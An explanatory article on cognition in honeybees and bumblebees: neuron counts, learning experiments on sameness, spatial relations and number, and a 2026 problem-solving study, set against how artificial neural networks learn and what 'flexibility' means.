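# Cognition in the honeybee's small brain and what it shows about flexibility in artificial neural networks

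## The bee brain, artificial neural networks and the meanings of flexibility

The western honeybee, *Apis mellifera*, lives in colonies of one queen, some males (drones) and many thousands of female workers. A worker spends about its first three weeks on tasks inside the dark hive, then becomes a forager and collects nectar, pollen and water from as far as several kilometres away. Foragers learn the colours, scents and shapes of rewarding flowers, find their way home, and use a movement called the waggle dance to tell nestmates the direction and distance of food. They do this with a brain that has a volume of about one cubic millimetre, weighs about one milligram and contains somewhat fewer than a million neurons.

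An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple numerical units and the connections between them. Training adjusts the connections until the program performs a task. Networks with many layers of units, called deep networks, now recognise images, write software and hold conversations. Biologists and AI researchers often compare these networks with animals, and a recurring claim is that a bee, despite its tiny brain, has a flexibility that current networks lack.

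### From instinct to cognition

Karl von Frisch, the Austrian zoologist who worked out the meaning of the honeybee's dance, wrote in 1962 that the bee's brain "is not made for thinking" and that instinct mainly governs what bees do. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, finds the remark striking from a man so captivated by the complexity of bee behaviour. Von Frisch had trained bees to colours by 1914, so he knew that they learn, and his doubt must have concerned something more than learning.

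Later researchers tested this doubt experimentally, mostly with two methods. In the first, free-flying bees, each marked with a spot of paint, visit a test site for sugar solution and choose between visual patterns. In the second, called proboscis extension conditioning, the bee is restrained in a small tube. An experimenter presents an odour just before touching the bee's antennae with sugar water, and after such pairings the odour alone makes the bee extend its tongue. Researchers can record from the restrained bee's brain while it learns, so much of what they know about its learning circuits concerns smell.

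Experimenters moved on from simple pairings to problems in which no single cue predicts the sugar. In negative patterning, odours A and B each bring sugar when presented alone, but not when presented together. Bees master this, so they must treat the mixture as something other than the sum of its parts. According to Giurfa, bees have also learned visual categories, rules such as "same" and "above", and simple number tasks. Instinct alone no longer explains these results, but whether any of them count as "thinking" depends on which simpler explanations each experiment excludes.

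### Counting and tracing the bee's neurons

The usual figure of a million is rounded up from a hand count. Witthöft (1967), in *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene*, cut the brain of a single worker into slices 6 micrometres thick, about the diameter of the most common cell nuclei, drew the nuclei on paper at 1,120-fold magnification and counted them. Doubling the count for one half of the brain gave 851,458 cells. The margin of error is 15 per cent either way, mainly because a large nucleus can appear in two neighbouring slices. Glia, the supporting cells of nervous tissue, make up a little over 5 per cent of the total, which leaves about 810,000 neurons, the number that Pfeffer and Wolf (2020) use in *Arthropod spatial cognition*. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* quotes 960,000 from a 2001 review, a figure near the top of Witthöft's error range for all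 cells, including glia.

Researchers can check the older estimates from slices with a faster method, which Stolte (2021) describes in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*. They blend the brain into a soup, which frees the nuclei from their cells, and then count the nuclei. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge from general trends*, applied this method to 32 species of bees, wasps and ants and obtained totals comparable with the older estimates. Blending destroys the anatomy, though, so figures for separate regions of the bee brain still come from slices.

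Half of the worker's brain cells, 432,712 in Witthöft's count, are in the optic lobes behind the eyes. Another 40 per cent, 339,488, are in the mushroom bodies, paired structures that combine input from several senses and are needed for some kinds of learning. Drones have about 1.2 million brain cells, but the extra cells are in the optic lobes, and their mushroom bodies contain fewer cells than a worker's. A cockroach also has about 1.2 million neurons. Pfeffer and Wolf therefore consider absolute counts a poor guide to cognitive power, since cell density and wiring also matter.

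The wiring for smell is the best known. *Olfactory coding in honeybees* (Paoli and Galizia, 2021) gives numbers for each side of the brain. Some 60,000 sensory neurons in the antenna send fibres to the antennal lobe, where they end in about 163 small knots of tissue called glomeruli. About 800 projection neurons carry the processed signal onward, many of them to the mushroom body and its roughly 184,000 Kenyon cells. The pathway narrows at the projection neurons, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio, then widens more than two-hundredfold at the Kenyon cells, although some of these receive vision instead of smell. Only a few Kenyon cells respond to any one odour. This sparse coding keeps the patterns for different odours apart, so learning about one odour need not disturb what the bee knows about another.

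*Categorizing Visual Information in Subpopulations of Honeybee Mushroom Body Output Neurons* describes how signals from the compound eyes pass through three stages of the optic lobe, the lamina, medulla and lobula, before projection neurons carry them to the mushroom bodies. In *Analysis of Dendritic Specializations in Two Classes of Kenyon Cells*, Nicolaidou, el Jundi and colleagues (2026) put the total number of Kenyon cells in the two mushroom bodies at about 368,000. The lip of each cup-shaped input region receives smell signals, the collar receives visual signals, and the basal ring receives both. The input branches of each Kenyon cell the team reconstructed stayed within either the lip or the collar. Because these cells each handle one sense, much of the combining of smell and vision must happen in the basal ring or further downstream.

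The central complex, a group of structures on the midline of the brain, is essential for homing in the insects that researchers have studied most closely. In *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex*, Sayre and colleagues traced more than 1,300 of its neurons in a bumblebee and found that key features, including the internal compass, were nearly identical to those of the fruit fly. No complete wiring diagram of the bee brain exists. The largest brain map to date covers a male fruit fly and contains 166,700 neurons, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain announced the map in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*.

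### How a deep network learns

Each unit in a deep network holds a number. To compute it, the program multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. It then adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones.

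Negative patterning, which requires responding to each of two odours alone but not to their mixture, shows why layers matter. Suppose a single layer of weights connects two odour inputs to one output, which responds when the sum passes a threshold. If each odour alone exceeds the threshold and clean air does not, the mixture must exceed it too, so the network responds when it should not. Adding an intermediate unit that becomes active only for the mixture, and that has a strong negative weight to the output, solves the problem.

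Nobody sets these weights by hand. Training starts from random values, compares the network's output with the desired one, and changes each weight a little by the rule

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where w is the weight and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The term ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would grow if this weight grew. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With a weight of 0.80, a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.795. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the slopes for all the weights in one sweep from the output back to the input. The whole procedure, gradient descent, repeats the step over a great many examples. A large language model goes through it mainly by predicting the next fragment of text, trillions of times over, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions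 and solve problems.

Developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged after release, because one set of weights serves a very large number of users, any change would require new safety tests, and training on new material can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. But a model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. If a user supplies a few invented words with their meanings, a language model can use them correctly in its next sentence. This is in-context learning, which became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. The examples are part of the input, so they change the network's activity without changing its weights. For each fragment of text, a mechanism called attention computes how much to draw on every earlier fragment.

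The adaptation lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input, unless other software saves notes and supplies them later. A bee's long-term memory has a more durable basis. For example, earlier work reviewed by Nicolaidou and colleagues found that when bees form a stable memory of an odour, the endings of projection neurons become denser in the lip of the mushroom body.

### Why neurons and parameters are different units

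Popular comparisons set the bee's million neurons against the hundreds of billions of parameters in a language model. Nearly all of those parameters are weights, whose nearest biological counterpart is the synapse, the contact through which one neuron affects another. Neurons correspond loosely to units. An animal can have far more synapses than neurons. Dattaro reports in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement* that a larval fruit fly has 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses, or about 180 synapses per neuron. Nobody has counted a honeybee's synapses. At the larval fly's ratio it would have about 150 million, while a commonly quoted guess is a billion.

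| System | Neurons or units | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Larval fruit fly, central nervous system | 3,016 neurons | 548,000 synapses |
| Honeybee worker, brain | about 810,000 neurons | roughly 150 million to 1 billion synapses (estimate) |
| Human, brain | about 86 billion neurons | roughly 100 trillion synapses (estimate) |
| GPT-3, language model of 2020 | about 4.7 million units in its feed-forward layers | 175 billion parameters |

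GPT-3 has about six times as many units as a bee brain and somewhere between 175 and 1,200 times as many connections. Some newer models have a trillion parameters or more, though many of these use only a fraction of their parameters for any one piece of text.

Even synapses and weights correspond only loosely. A weight is a single number that stays the same until training changes it. The strength of a synapse can change within a fraction of a second and also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as octopamine that alter the way many neurons respond or learn. In another respect, a weight does more than a synapse, because a language model applies the same weights to every fragment of a text, while a synapse belongs to one place in one circuit. The ratio of synapses to weights therefore cannot show which system is more capable or more efficient.

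### The claim about flexibility, in five senses

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that no one could build a machine that could make a nest or stalk prey, and that AI was far from the intelligence of a mouse or even a spider. He did not expect larger versions of the existing methods to close the gap. The same criticism motivated a simulation of foraging and dancing bees, published as a preprint in 2020. AI had succeeded at games, translation and medical diagnosis, but each success was narrow. A translation program, for example, could only translate.

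The translation example is out of date, because a single language model can now translate, program and answer questions about photographs without retraining between tasks. Zador's examples are harder to dismiss, but they don't separate inborn skill, learning and having a body. "Flexibility" has several senses that need to be distinguished before anyone can test for it, and five of them are useful.

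Learning from few trials is the easiest kind of flexibility to measure. A honeybee can form a memory of an odour after a single pairing with sugar, whereas a deep network that starts from random weights typically needs a great many examples. However, a newly emerged bee already has a brain that evolution has shaped for flowers, and a language model that picks up a pattern from three examples has already been trained extensively. Researchers comparing such systems therefore have to state what evolution or earlier training had given each one before the first trial.

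Transferring a rule to new stimuli means, for instance, learning to choose the matching colour and then choosing the matching pattern without further training. Experimenters check this with a transfer test, in which they present new stimuli without reward. The main worry with bees is that they could make the same choices using a simpler feature of the display, such as its total area or edge length, whereas with language models it is that the "new" items, or very similar ones, were in the training data.

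A foraging bee whose flowers stop producing nectar must learn new ones, ideally without forgetting the way home or the old patch. AI researchers call learning throughout life without erasing old skills "continual learning". In-context learning is only a partial substitute because it does not change the network's weights.

An animal's priorities may also change with its internal state while its knowledge stays the same. A hungry bee extends its tongue to sugar. Paoli and Galizia note that alarm pheromone, a scent that bees release when they sting, makes other bees readier to attack and worse at learning about rewards. A language model has no hunger, but an instruction can immediately reorder its priorities, and an engineer can give a robot a variable for its battery charge. The argument here is partly about what should count as an internal state.

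The most demanding sense of flexibility is solving an untrained problem, which means reaching a goal in a way that nobody has rewarded or demonstrated. Testing for this requires knowing the solver's history. An experimenter who rears a bee in the laboratory can know nearly everything it has encountered, but must still rule out lucky trial and error and inborn routines that happen to fit the task. A large language model's history is harder to establish, because its training text is too vast for anyone to read and developers seldom publish it.

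## Training experiments: what honeybees learn about relations and numbers

Evidence that honeybees can transfer a rule to new stimuli comes mainly from experiments with free-flying foragers. Researchers train them one at a time, which is slow, and the bees can leave at any time. In *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) trained 21 bees over three summers and lost another 37 partway through because the bees stopped coming or bad weather interrupted their foraging.

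### How researchers train and test a free-flying bee

A researcher sets out weak sugar solution near the hive, which keeps several dozen foragers visiting. The researcher then offers one forager a cotton bud soaked in a stronger solution, carries the bee on the bud to the test site and marks it while it drinks. After a few such trips, the bee flies to the site by itself.

The usual apparatus is a Y-maze, a box with an entrance, a decision chamber and two arms. From the chamber, the bee can see a display on the back wall of each arm. In Guiraud and colleagues' version, the displays stood 15 centimetres from the chamber, and a tube in the middle of each led to a drop of liquid. The correct display had sugar solution behind it, and the wrong one had quinine, a bitter substance that bees avoid. After drinking, the bee flew home to unload and came back 3 to 10 minutes later. Meanwhile, the researchers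 put up new displays and changed the correct side in an irregular order, so a bee that always turned left would often be wrong. Each bee took between 8 and 16 hours to complete fifty training trials and the tests.

Researchers constantly have to guard against bees using scent to find the sugar. Guiraud and colleagues filmed two bees in a pilot study and saw them brush the feeders with their antennae while flying past, too briefly to notice with the naked eye. A bee could find the sugar that way without looking at the display, so the team put the sugar deeper inside the tube and used each paper display only once.

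Training bees individually also matters for the statistics. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, criticises an experiment in which a whole bumblebee colony had access to the arena. Nobody could tell how many recorded choices came from the same few bees, so the total could not show what any individual had learned.

The evidence that bees learn a general rule then comes from the transfer test. A bee that has learned to choose blue after seeing blue, and yellow after seeing yellow, may have one rule about matching or two separate habits about colours. If it now sees a vertical grating and chooses the vertical grating over a horizontal one, the colour habits cannot explain the choice. Researchers leave out the sugar during the test so that the bee cannot smell the answer or learn it on the spot, and they swap the sides halfway through to cancel any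 preference for left or right. They score the percentage of correct choices, which would be 50 per cent if the bee were guessing. Most successful results in this field are between 60 and 80 per cent.

Passing a transfer test shows that a bee did not just memorize particular training items, but it does not show which rule the bee used, because different rules can give the same answers for the new items. Nearly all the disputes about bee concepts arise from this ambiguity. The bees are also experienced foragers, and Giurfa accepts that they may have learned something in the field that helps them in the maze. In some of these tasks, though, their first choices are random, so they do not seem to arrive with a preference for the right answer.

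### Sameness and difference

Giurfa's review describes the design of the experiment that began this research, published in 2001. It used delayed matching-to-sample, in which the animal sees a sample and must then choose the option that matches it. Each bee passed a sample at the entrance of a Y-maze and then found two displays in the arms, one identical to the sample and one different. The sample brought no reward and changed between visits. One group trained with blue and yellow discs and another with vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings, each for 60 trials.

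In the transfer tests, bees trained on colours chose the grating that matched the sample, and bees trained on gratings chose the matching colour, although neither group had seen such stimuli in the maze before. Transfer also occurred between smells and colours. These bees learned to match within one sense and then did so within the other, so they did not have to match a smell to a colour. Other bees received sugar for choosing the display that differed from the sample, and they learned to do so.

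To match a sample, a bee must remember it on the way to the choice. In *Visual working memory in decision making by honey bees*, Zhang, Bock and colleagues measured how long this memory lasts. They increased the delay between sample and choice by lengthening the tunnel between them, according to Science News Explores' *Little bee brains that could*. Performance fell exponentially, so the bees lost about the same fraction of their remaining advantage over guessing with each extra second. The memory lasts about five seconds, similar to the short-term memory of birds in comparable tasks.

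A 2015 experiment removed the delay. Bees saw three coloured discs at once, two alike and one different, and had to choose either the odd one or one of the pair. They learned both versions of the task and transferred them to new colours. Giurfa points out that these bees could have used number instead of sameness, by telling one disc of a colour from two.

Giurfa argues convincingly against critics who attribute sameness learning to flower constancy, the habit of staying with one kind of flower while it provides food. Flower constancy depends on having fed at that flower, but the sample in the maze never provided food. A bee that merely stuck to what it had just seen would also fail when the correct display was the one that differed from the sample.

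*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* raises a harder objection, that animals can solve matching tasks by responding to how much the stimuli vary, without representing any relation between them. Only the display that differs from the sample adds something new to what the bee has just seen. If a bee's brain produced a signal for recently encountered stimuli, the bee could learn to approach whatever triggered that signal in the matching task and avoid it in the difference task. The signal would work for colours, gratings and smells, so transfer between senses does not rule out this explanation. In *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) presented a small mushroom-body model that learns both tasks without executive control.

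Whether familiarity of this kind would count as a concept depends partly on the definition. Giurfa uses the criterion that researchers apply to pigeons and monkeys, which is successful transfer to new stimuli. By that criterion, honeybees have the concept, whatever the mechanism. The experiments show that bees have a general ability to match, but not that they can think about sameness apart from matching.

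### Above, below and larger

In 2011 Aurore Avarguès-Weber, Adrian Dyer and Martin Giurfa reported that honeybees had learned the spatial relations "above" and "below". Every display contained a fixed reference shape, such as a black cross, with another shape above or below it. Half the bees found sugar at displays with the other shape above the reference, and half at displays with it below. The other shape varied during 50 training trials. The bees still chose correctly in a transfer test, where that shape was one they had not seen in training.

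Guiraud and colleagues repeated the experiment with high-speed cameras over the maze. Of the 19 bees they analysed, 11 met a fairly lenient standard for learning the task, whereas every bee had succeeded in 2011. The researchers took more care to remove scent during training and left the lid off the maze for filming, and either change may have made the task harder. The successful bees chose correctly in 66 per cent of their last ten trials, and 64 per cent of their first choices in the transfer test were correct, so they passed on the usual measure.

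However, the films showed that the successful bees, as a group, did not reliably pick the correct arm from the decision chamber, where they could have compared the two displays. Most bees had a favourite side and went there first. Once inside an arm, they flew up to the lower shape in 64 per cent of cases and to the upper one in only 14 per cent, and usually went to a feeder next. A bee trained on "above" needs to know only whether the lower shape is the cross. If it is, the bee can feed, and if not, it should try the other arm. The successful bees abandoned a wrong arm on 19 per cent of visits, compared with 6 per cent for the unsuccessful bees.

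This strategy also solves the transfer test, because the cross is still there and a bee that has learned "cross at the bottom" or "anything but the cross at the bottom" can ignore the new shape. The transfer test was therefore too weak to support the conclusion from 2011. However, the films do not rule out that some honeybees can learn the relation. By the end of training, one bee chose the correct arm from the decision chamber in nine of ten visits, and the group's preference for the correct arm fell just short of statistical significance.

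In a 2012 experiment by Avarguès-Weber and co-workers, bees had to handle two relations together. The rewarded displays always showed two different images in a particular arrangement, either one above the other or side by side. With unfamiliar images, the bees preferred displays that satisfied both conditions. Bees cannot tell whether two images differ by inspecting only one, so the shortcut that Guiraud and colleagues filmed would not be enough here. Guiraud and colleagues recommend analysing flight paths in the other concept tasks too, to see whether the bees simplify those in some other way.

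Reward history also makes judgements of relative size hard to interpret. In *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees*, Avarguès-Weber, d’Amaro and colleagues (2014) trained 26 bees for 80 choices each on yellow squares and diamonds with edges from 1 to 6 centimetres long. Half the bees had to choose the larger of two sizes and half the smaller. The same 3-centimetre square could bring sugar on one visit and quinine on the next, depending on the size it was paired with. In an unrewarded test with two new sizes, 2.5 and 4.5 centimetres, both groups chose correctly 73 per cent of the time.

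But the sizes had not paid equally often. For a bee trained on "smaller", a shape of edge length k (in whole centimetres) was the correct one in a share of its appearances equal to

(6 − k) / 5

because it appeared once with each of the five other sizes and won against the larger ones. Sizes 2 and 3 therefore brought sugar 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and sizes 4 and 5 only 40 and 20 per cent. A bee that had learned the average value of each size, and no relation at all, would also prefer 2.5 centimetres to 4.5. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues discuss this problem and think the explanation unlikely. Their best evidence for a rule is that ten bees transferred their choice to blue stars, with about 63 per cent correct. The stars had the same two widths as the test squares, however, so learned values for absolute size could have carried over to them as well.

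Sixteen other bees saw violet stars and chose at random. Violet barely contrasted with the grey background for the green-sensitive receptors that honeybees use to see edges and shapes. Failing a transfer test therefore does not prove that a bee lacks the rule, because the bee may not see the shapes clearly.

Bees may also change strategies during training. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) describe their earlier work on relative size in bumblebees. The bees passed the unrewarded test, but the order of their choices showed that they had switched midway through training to a simpler strategy of staying with an option while it gave sugar and changing after a bitter taste. A success rate averaged over a whole session would have hidden the switch.

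### Matching, ordering and calculating with small numbers

Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, adapted the matching task to test numerosity, the number of items in a display. About 20 bees flew past a sample of two or three blue dots, then through a one-metre tunnel into a chamber with two displays. At first the correct display was an exact copy of the sample. After three days of training, the bees chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

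The team then removed the other similarities step by step. With the dots in new random positions, the bees scored 79 per cent for samples of two and 70 per cent for samples of three. They still matched the number when yellow stars replaced the dots, and when the sample had blue dots and the choices had yellow lemons. They also succeeded when the two choices had equal total area, equal total edge length, or items in straight lines of equal length, so that three dots no longer formed a triangle. Some displays contained a lure, such as a purple flower that appeared in both the sample and the wrong choice.

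Bees trained to match the numbers two and three could not reliably match larger numbers. They could match a sample of three when the alternative was four, without practice on four, but could not reliably match a sample of four when the alternative was three. They also failed at four against five, four against six and five against six. Poor discrimination does not fully explain the failure with four, because the bees could tell three from four when three was the sample. The matching rule they learned seems to have been tied to the numbers they had practised.

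Gross and colleagues left sugar behind the correct display during these tests, which is unusual. They wanted the same bees to keep returning for a long series of tests and feared that unrewarded visits would discourage them. They analysed only each bee's first choice on each visit, and they trained new bees for a control test with fresh maze parts and no feeder. Those bees still matched three items in 78 per cent of choices and two items in 74 per cent, so smell is not a good explanation for the results.

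The limit of about four items depends on the training method. In 2019 Scarlett Howard and co-workers compared bees that received only sugar for correct choices with bees that also tasted quinine after errors. The sugar-only group did not learn to tell four items from larger numbers, but the group that also tasted quinine could tell even four from five. The risk of a bitter taste evidently makes bees look more carefully. An upper limit found with sugar alone may therefore reflect the bees' motivation as much as their brains' capacity.

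Howard's group had already studied ordering, rather than matching, in an experiment published in 2018. Bees learned to choose either the display with more shapes or the one with fewer, and then saw a blank display for the first time. Bees trained on "fewer" preferred the blank to a display with one shape, so they placed an empty set below one. This is some evidence that they were not relying on a simple memory of past rewards. For bees trained with one to four shapes, the single shape had always been the correct answer, so such a memory would have favoured it over the unfamiliar blank.

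The arithmetic experiment followed in 2019, and Giusti (2026) describes it in *The Math Skills of Honey Bess*, an interview with Mirko Zanon of the University of Trento. Each bee saw a sample group of shapes at the entrance of a Y-maze. If the shapes were blue, the correct choice had one more shape than the sample, and if they were yellow, it had one fewer. Fourteen bees each made 100 training choices. In tests with a sample number they had not practised, they chose correctly between 60 and 75 per cent of the time.

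The review *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* lists "rudimentary arithmetic and an understanding of zero" among the bee's abilities. But a bee could solve many of the colour-cued arithmetic problems with the weaker rule "blue means more, yellow means less". Only trials in which both options are larger than the sample or both are smaller, such as a choice between three and four after two blue shapes, require the bee to add or subtract exactly one. Preferring a blank card to a card with one dot requires the bee to treat an empty set as the lowest in an order of quantities, which is much less than the mathematical concept of zero involves.

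Howard's group also trained bees to match signs with quantities. One set of bees learned that one sign stood for two items and another for three, and could pick the right quantity after seeing the sign. Other bees learned to pick the right sign after seeing the quantity. Both sets could still do the task when the items had new colours, shapes and arrangements, but neither could reverse what it had learned. People use symbols in both directions, so a child who knows that "3" means three objects can also pick "3" when shown three objects.

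In *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, Giurfa, Marcout and colleagues (2022) report experiments with 134 bees. They trained bees to collect sugar at a central display with a fixed number of items. For the test, they replaced it with two mirror-image displays, one on the left and one on the right, which both showed the same new number of items. Bees trained on three items flew first to the left in 26 of 28 tests when the displays had one item, and to the right in 22 of 28 tests when they had five. When the displays had three items, bees trained on one tended to fly to the right and bees trained on five to the left. This was also true when the experimenter running the test did not know how the bee had been trained.

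A later study found only part of this pattern. In an article republished by News Arena India, its researchers report that their bees preferred larger numbers on the right but did not prefer smaller ones on the left, perhaps because of a general bias towards the right. The finding that bees link number to space looks sound, but how strongly they link smaller numbers to the left is uncertain.

### Number or something that varies with number

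Five dots differ from two in more than number. If the dots are all the same size, five have more total area. If the researcher shrinks them to equalise the area, five still have more total edge. They also usually have a larger convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around the group, and a higher spatial frequency, a measure of how often a pattern alternates between dark and light. An animal that responds to any of these differences can appear to judge number.

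MaBouDi and colleagues examined the displays from the 2018 experiment on zero. Total black area was constant, but edge length and spatial frequency both rose closely with the number of shapes (correlations of 0.93 and 0.92, where 1 would be perfect). Convex hull was less strongly correlated with number (0.44). They then trained 20 honeybees, in Finland and China, with the same displays. Ten had to choose the display with more shapes and ten the one with fewer. The bees needed an average of 41 choices to reach the standard of eight correct in ten consecutive choices, and then took three unrewarded tests.

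| Test | What the displays offered | What a bee using number should do | What the bees did |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shape | Number and the other cues agreed | Follow its training | 71% of choices followed the training |
| Equal number | Two shapes on every display, but different edge length, convex hull and spatial frequency | Show no preference | 67.5% of choices followed the other cues |
| Opposed cues | Two shapes with more edge, hull and spatial frequency against three shapes with less | Follow number | 63% of choices followed the other cues |

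The bees passed the test with a new shape, which resembles the usual transfer test. But when number conflicted with the other cues, they followed the other cues. Bees trained to choose more shapes preferred two shapes with a long outline to three with a shorter one. Different experimenters in the two countries found the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a local accident.

The study also included a model of only nine neurons that received spatial frequency but no information about number. It reproduced the main results of the zero experiment, including the preference for a blank display after training on "fewer". A blank card has no edges and no hull, so it ranks lowest on those measures as well as on number, and a preference for it cannot show which one the bees used. The same doubt applies to adding and subtracting, because an extra shape usually means more edge. MaBouDi and colleagues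 do not rule out a sense of number in animals, but they conclude that the usual displays cannot demonstrate one unless researchers also test the alternatives.

The main reply came in 2026. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, object to the way earlier analyses measured spatial frequency. To obtain the measure, MaBouDi and colleagues split each image mathematically into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and added up the strength of the waves:

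S = ∫ P(f) df, from f_min to f_max

Here f is the fineness of a wave, P(f) is its power in the image, and S is the total. The result depends on where the sum begins, and according to Zanon and colleagues, earlier analyses left out the low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark that bee vision relies on. Omitting them can create a correlation between spatial frequency and number that does not exist for the bee. After reanalysing the displays with these frequencies included, they conclude that spatial frequency does not drive the bees' choices and that the bees process number itself.

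The study reanalysed old displays and involved no new behavioural experiment, as Zanon says in the interview with Giusti. Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* wrongly reported that the team had used rewards and then analysed how well honeybees learned. Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* correctly describes a re-examination of earlier critiques, but its headline presents the question as settled. The eight authors also have a stake in the outcome. Howard, Avarguès-Weber, Garcia, Greentree and Dyer wrote the disputed work on zero, arithmetic and symbols, and Giurfa and Vallortigara have published other experiments on number in bees. That does not make their calculation wrong, and they are right that a cue matters only if the animal can perceive it, but an independent group should repeat the analysis.

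If the recalculation is correct, the nine-neuron model can no longer rely on the cue it was designed to use, although MaBouDi and colleagues note that it could use another. The behaviour of their 20 bees is harder to dismiss. In both conflict tests, edge length and convex hull predicted the same choice as spatial frequency. A better measure of spatial frequency does not explain why the bees preferred two shapes with more edge to three with less.

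The 2026 preprint *A numerical bias in honeybees* provides behavioural evidence on those other cues. It describes training free-flying bees to tell two items from four while total area and perimeter, or in another experiment the convex hull, varied along with number. The bees could therefore learn any of these cues, as they could among real flowers. In the transfer tests, most of the evidence suggested that they had used number, but individual bees differed. Some encoded number and ignored the other cues, while others switched between cues and favoured the non-numerical ones when these conflicted with number.

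That division may explain part of the disagreement. The bees in Finland and China behaved like the switching individuals, and a study's group average depends on how many bees of each kind it includes and which cues its displays make obvious. The number-line experiments also suggest that bees use number. In one, Giurfa and colleagues trained bees on three items with a total perimeter of 24 centimetres, then offered a rectangle of that perimeter on one side and a smaller rectangle on the other. The bees went left, where the number line places numbers smaller than three, in 73 per cent of first choices, regardless of which rectangle was there.

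Bees may also be learning something more general than number or size. In *Transfer from number to size reveals abstract coding of magnitude in honeybees*, Bortot, Stancher and Vallortigara (2020) trained bees to choose either the larger or the smaller number of items, then tested them with displays that had equal numbers of items but different sizes. Bees trained on the larger number went to the larger items, and those trained on the smaller number went to the smaller items. This suggests that bees can place several kinds of quantity on a common scale of "more" and "less". MaBouDi and colleagues, on the opposite side of the dispute, draw a similar conclusion because they regard a sense of magnitude as more basic than a sense of number. On this view, honeybees have an abstract ability that is inaccurately described as counting.

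Current evidence suggests that honeybees can use the number of items, at least up to about four, and that at least some individuals do so even when other cues are available. However, bees can also pass ordinary number tests without using number. Results from a single set of displays, such as those on zero and arithmetic, are therefore less secure than the finding that bees can tell two items from three.

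Equalising one visual cue usually makes another vary, so better displays alone will not settle whether bees use number. MaBouDi and colleagues propose varying all the cues during training, then showing many displays together in one unrewarded test, chosen so that each possible strategy would produce a different pattern of choices. They had already used this design with bumblebees and found no sign that the bees relied on area, edge length, convex hull or spatial frequency, but the bees might have used the time it took to scan all the shapes. A stronger test would involve more than one sense, because stimuli such as shapes and tones have no edge length or area in common. Monkeys have matched the total number of shapes and tones in a mixed series to a picture with the same number of squares.

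## Problem-solving experiments: what bumblebees do without training on the solution

A bee that passes a transfer test still flies to a display and drinks, as it did in training. Solving a problem without training on the solution requires it to do something new. The main evidence that insects can do this comes from the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, which forages readily in small indoor arenas.

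A bumblebee's brain has about one million neurons, slightly more than a honeybee worker's, according to Kovac (2026) in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*. A bumblebee's success therefore shows what a brain of roughly this size can do, but not that a honeybee would do the same. Unlike honeybees, bumblebees live in colonies of at most a few hundred workers and have no dance to tell foragers where food is, so each forager must find flowers and work out how to handle them largely by itself. Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* notes that whether other insects can solve the problem described next is an open question.

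### A ball, a pit and a flower on the ceiling

More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of chimpanzees, which eventually stacked boxes and climbed up to it. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues in Finland published a version of the experiment for bumblebees in the journal *Science*. Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* describes a round arena 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, too low for a bee to fly in and too high for it to touch the ceiling from the floor. The floor had four pits, each shaped to hold a small foam ball. A blue ring on the ceiling above one pit served as an artificial flower. To reach it, a bee had to roll the ball into that pit and climb on top.

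The researchers gave three groups of bees different experience before the test. The first group learned that the blue flower, then on the floor, held sugar solution. These bees also encountered the ball, and later had to push it off the flower to drink. The second group learned about the flower but never encountered the ball, and the third had no experience of either. Each bee then had a single test of up to 15 minutes, according to *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the dataset that accompanies the paper.

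Nearly 75 per cent of the first group solved the problem. Loukola told Courthouse News that he had expected 15 to 20 per cent. *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) reports that the other two groups did worse, and about equally badly, but Prisco writes that neither group could solve it.

The unprepared bees did worse than the prepared ones, which rules out the possibility that any bee shut in with a ball and a flower tends to end up on the ball by accident. But the prepared bees also made more attempts, and a bee that pushes a ball around more has more chances to drop it into the right pit. A better test of skill is how often bees succeed for a given amount of ball rolling. Bhambore and colleagues reported that the prepared bees handled the ball more efficiently and in a more structured way, which favours skill over activity alone as the explanation.

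### Hiding the flower

A bee might also steer the ball without any plan. If it likes the sight of blue, and the blue ring looks larger as it pushes the ball one way, the view could reward each step. Bumblebees also roll balls when they gain nothing from doing so. In an interview for Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), Loukola accepted that play and chance could explain the first experiment. The team therefore ran three more tests in which walls blocked the view of the flower from the ball's starting place.

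| Test | What the bee could see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open arena | The flower throughout | Nearly 75% of fully prepared bees succeeded |
| One barrier with a small opening | No flower from the ball's starting point, but possibly a glimpse near the opening | 16 of 22 bees succeeded |
| Three barriers in a row | Less of the flower along the way | No significant difference from control bees |
| Two compartments, one with the flower | No flower from the ball's starting point | 23 of 30 bees succeeded, 16 of them without first taking the ball to the wrong side |

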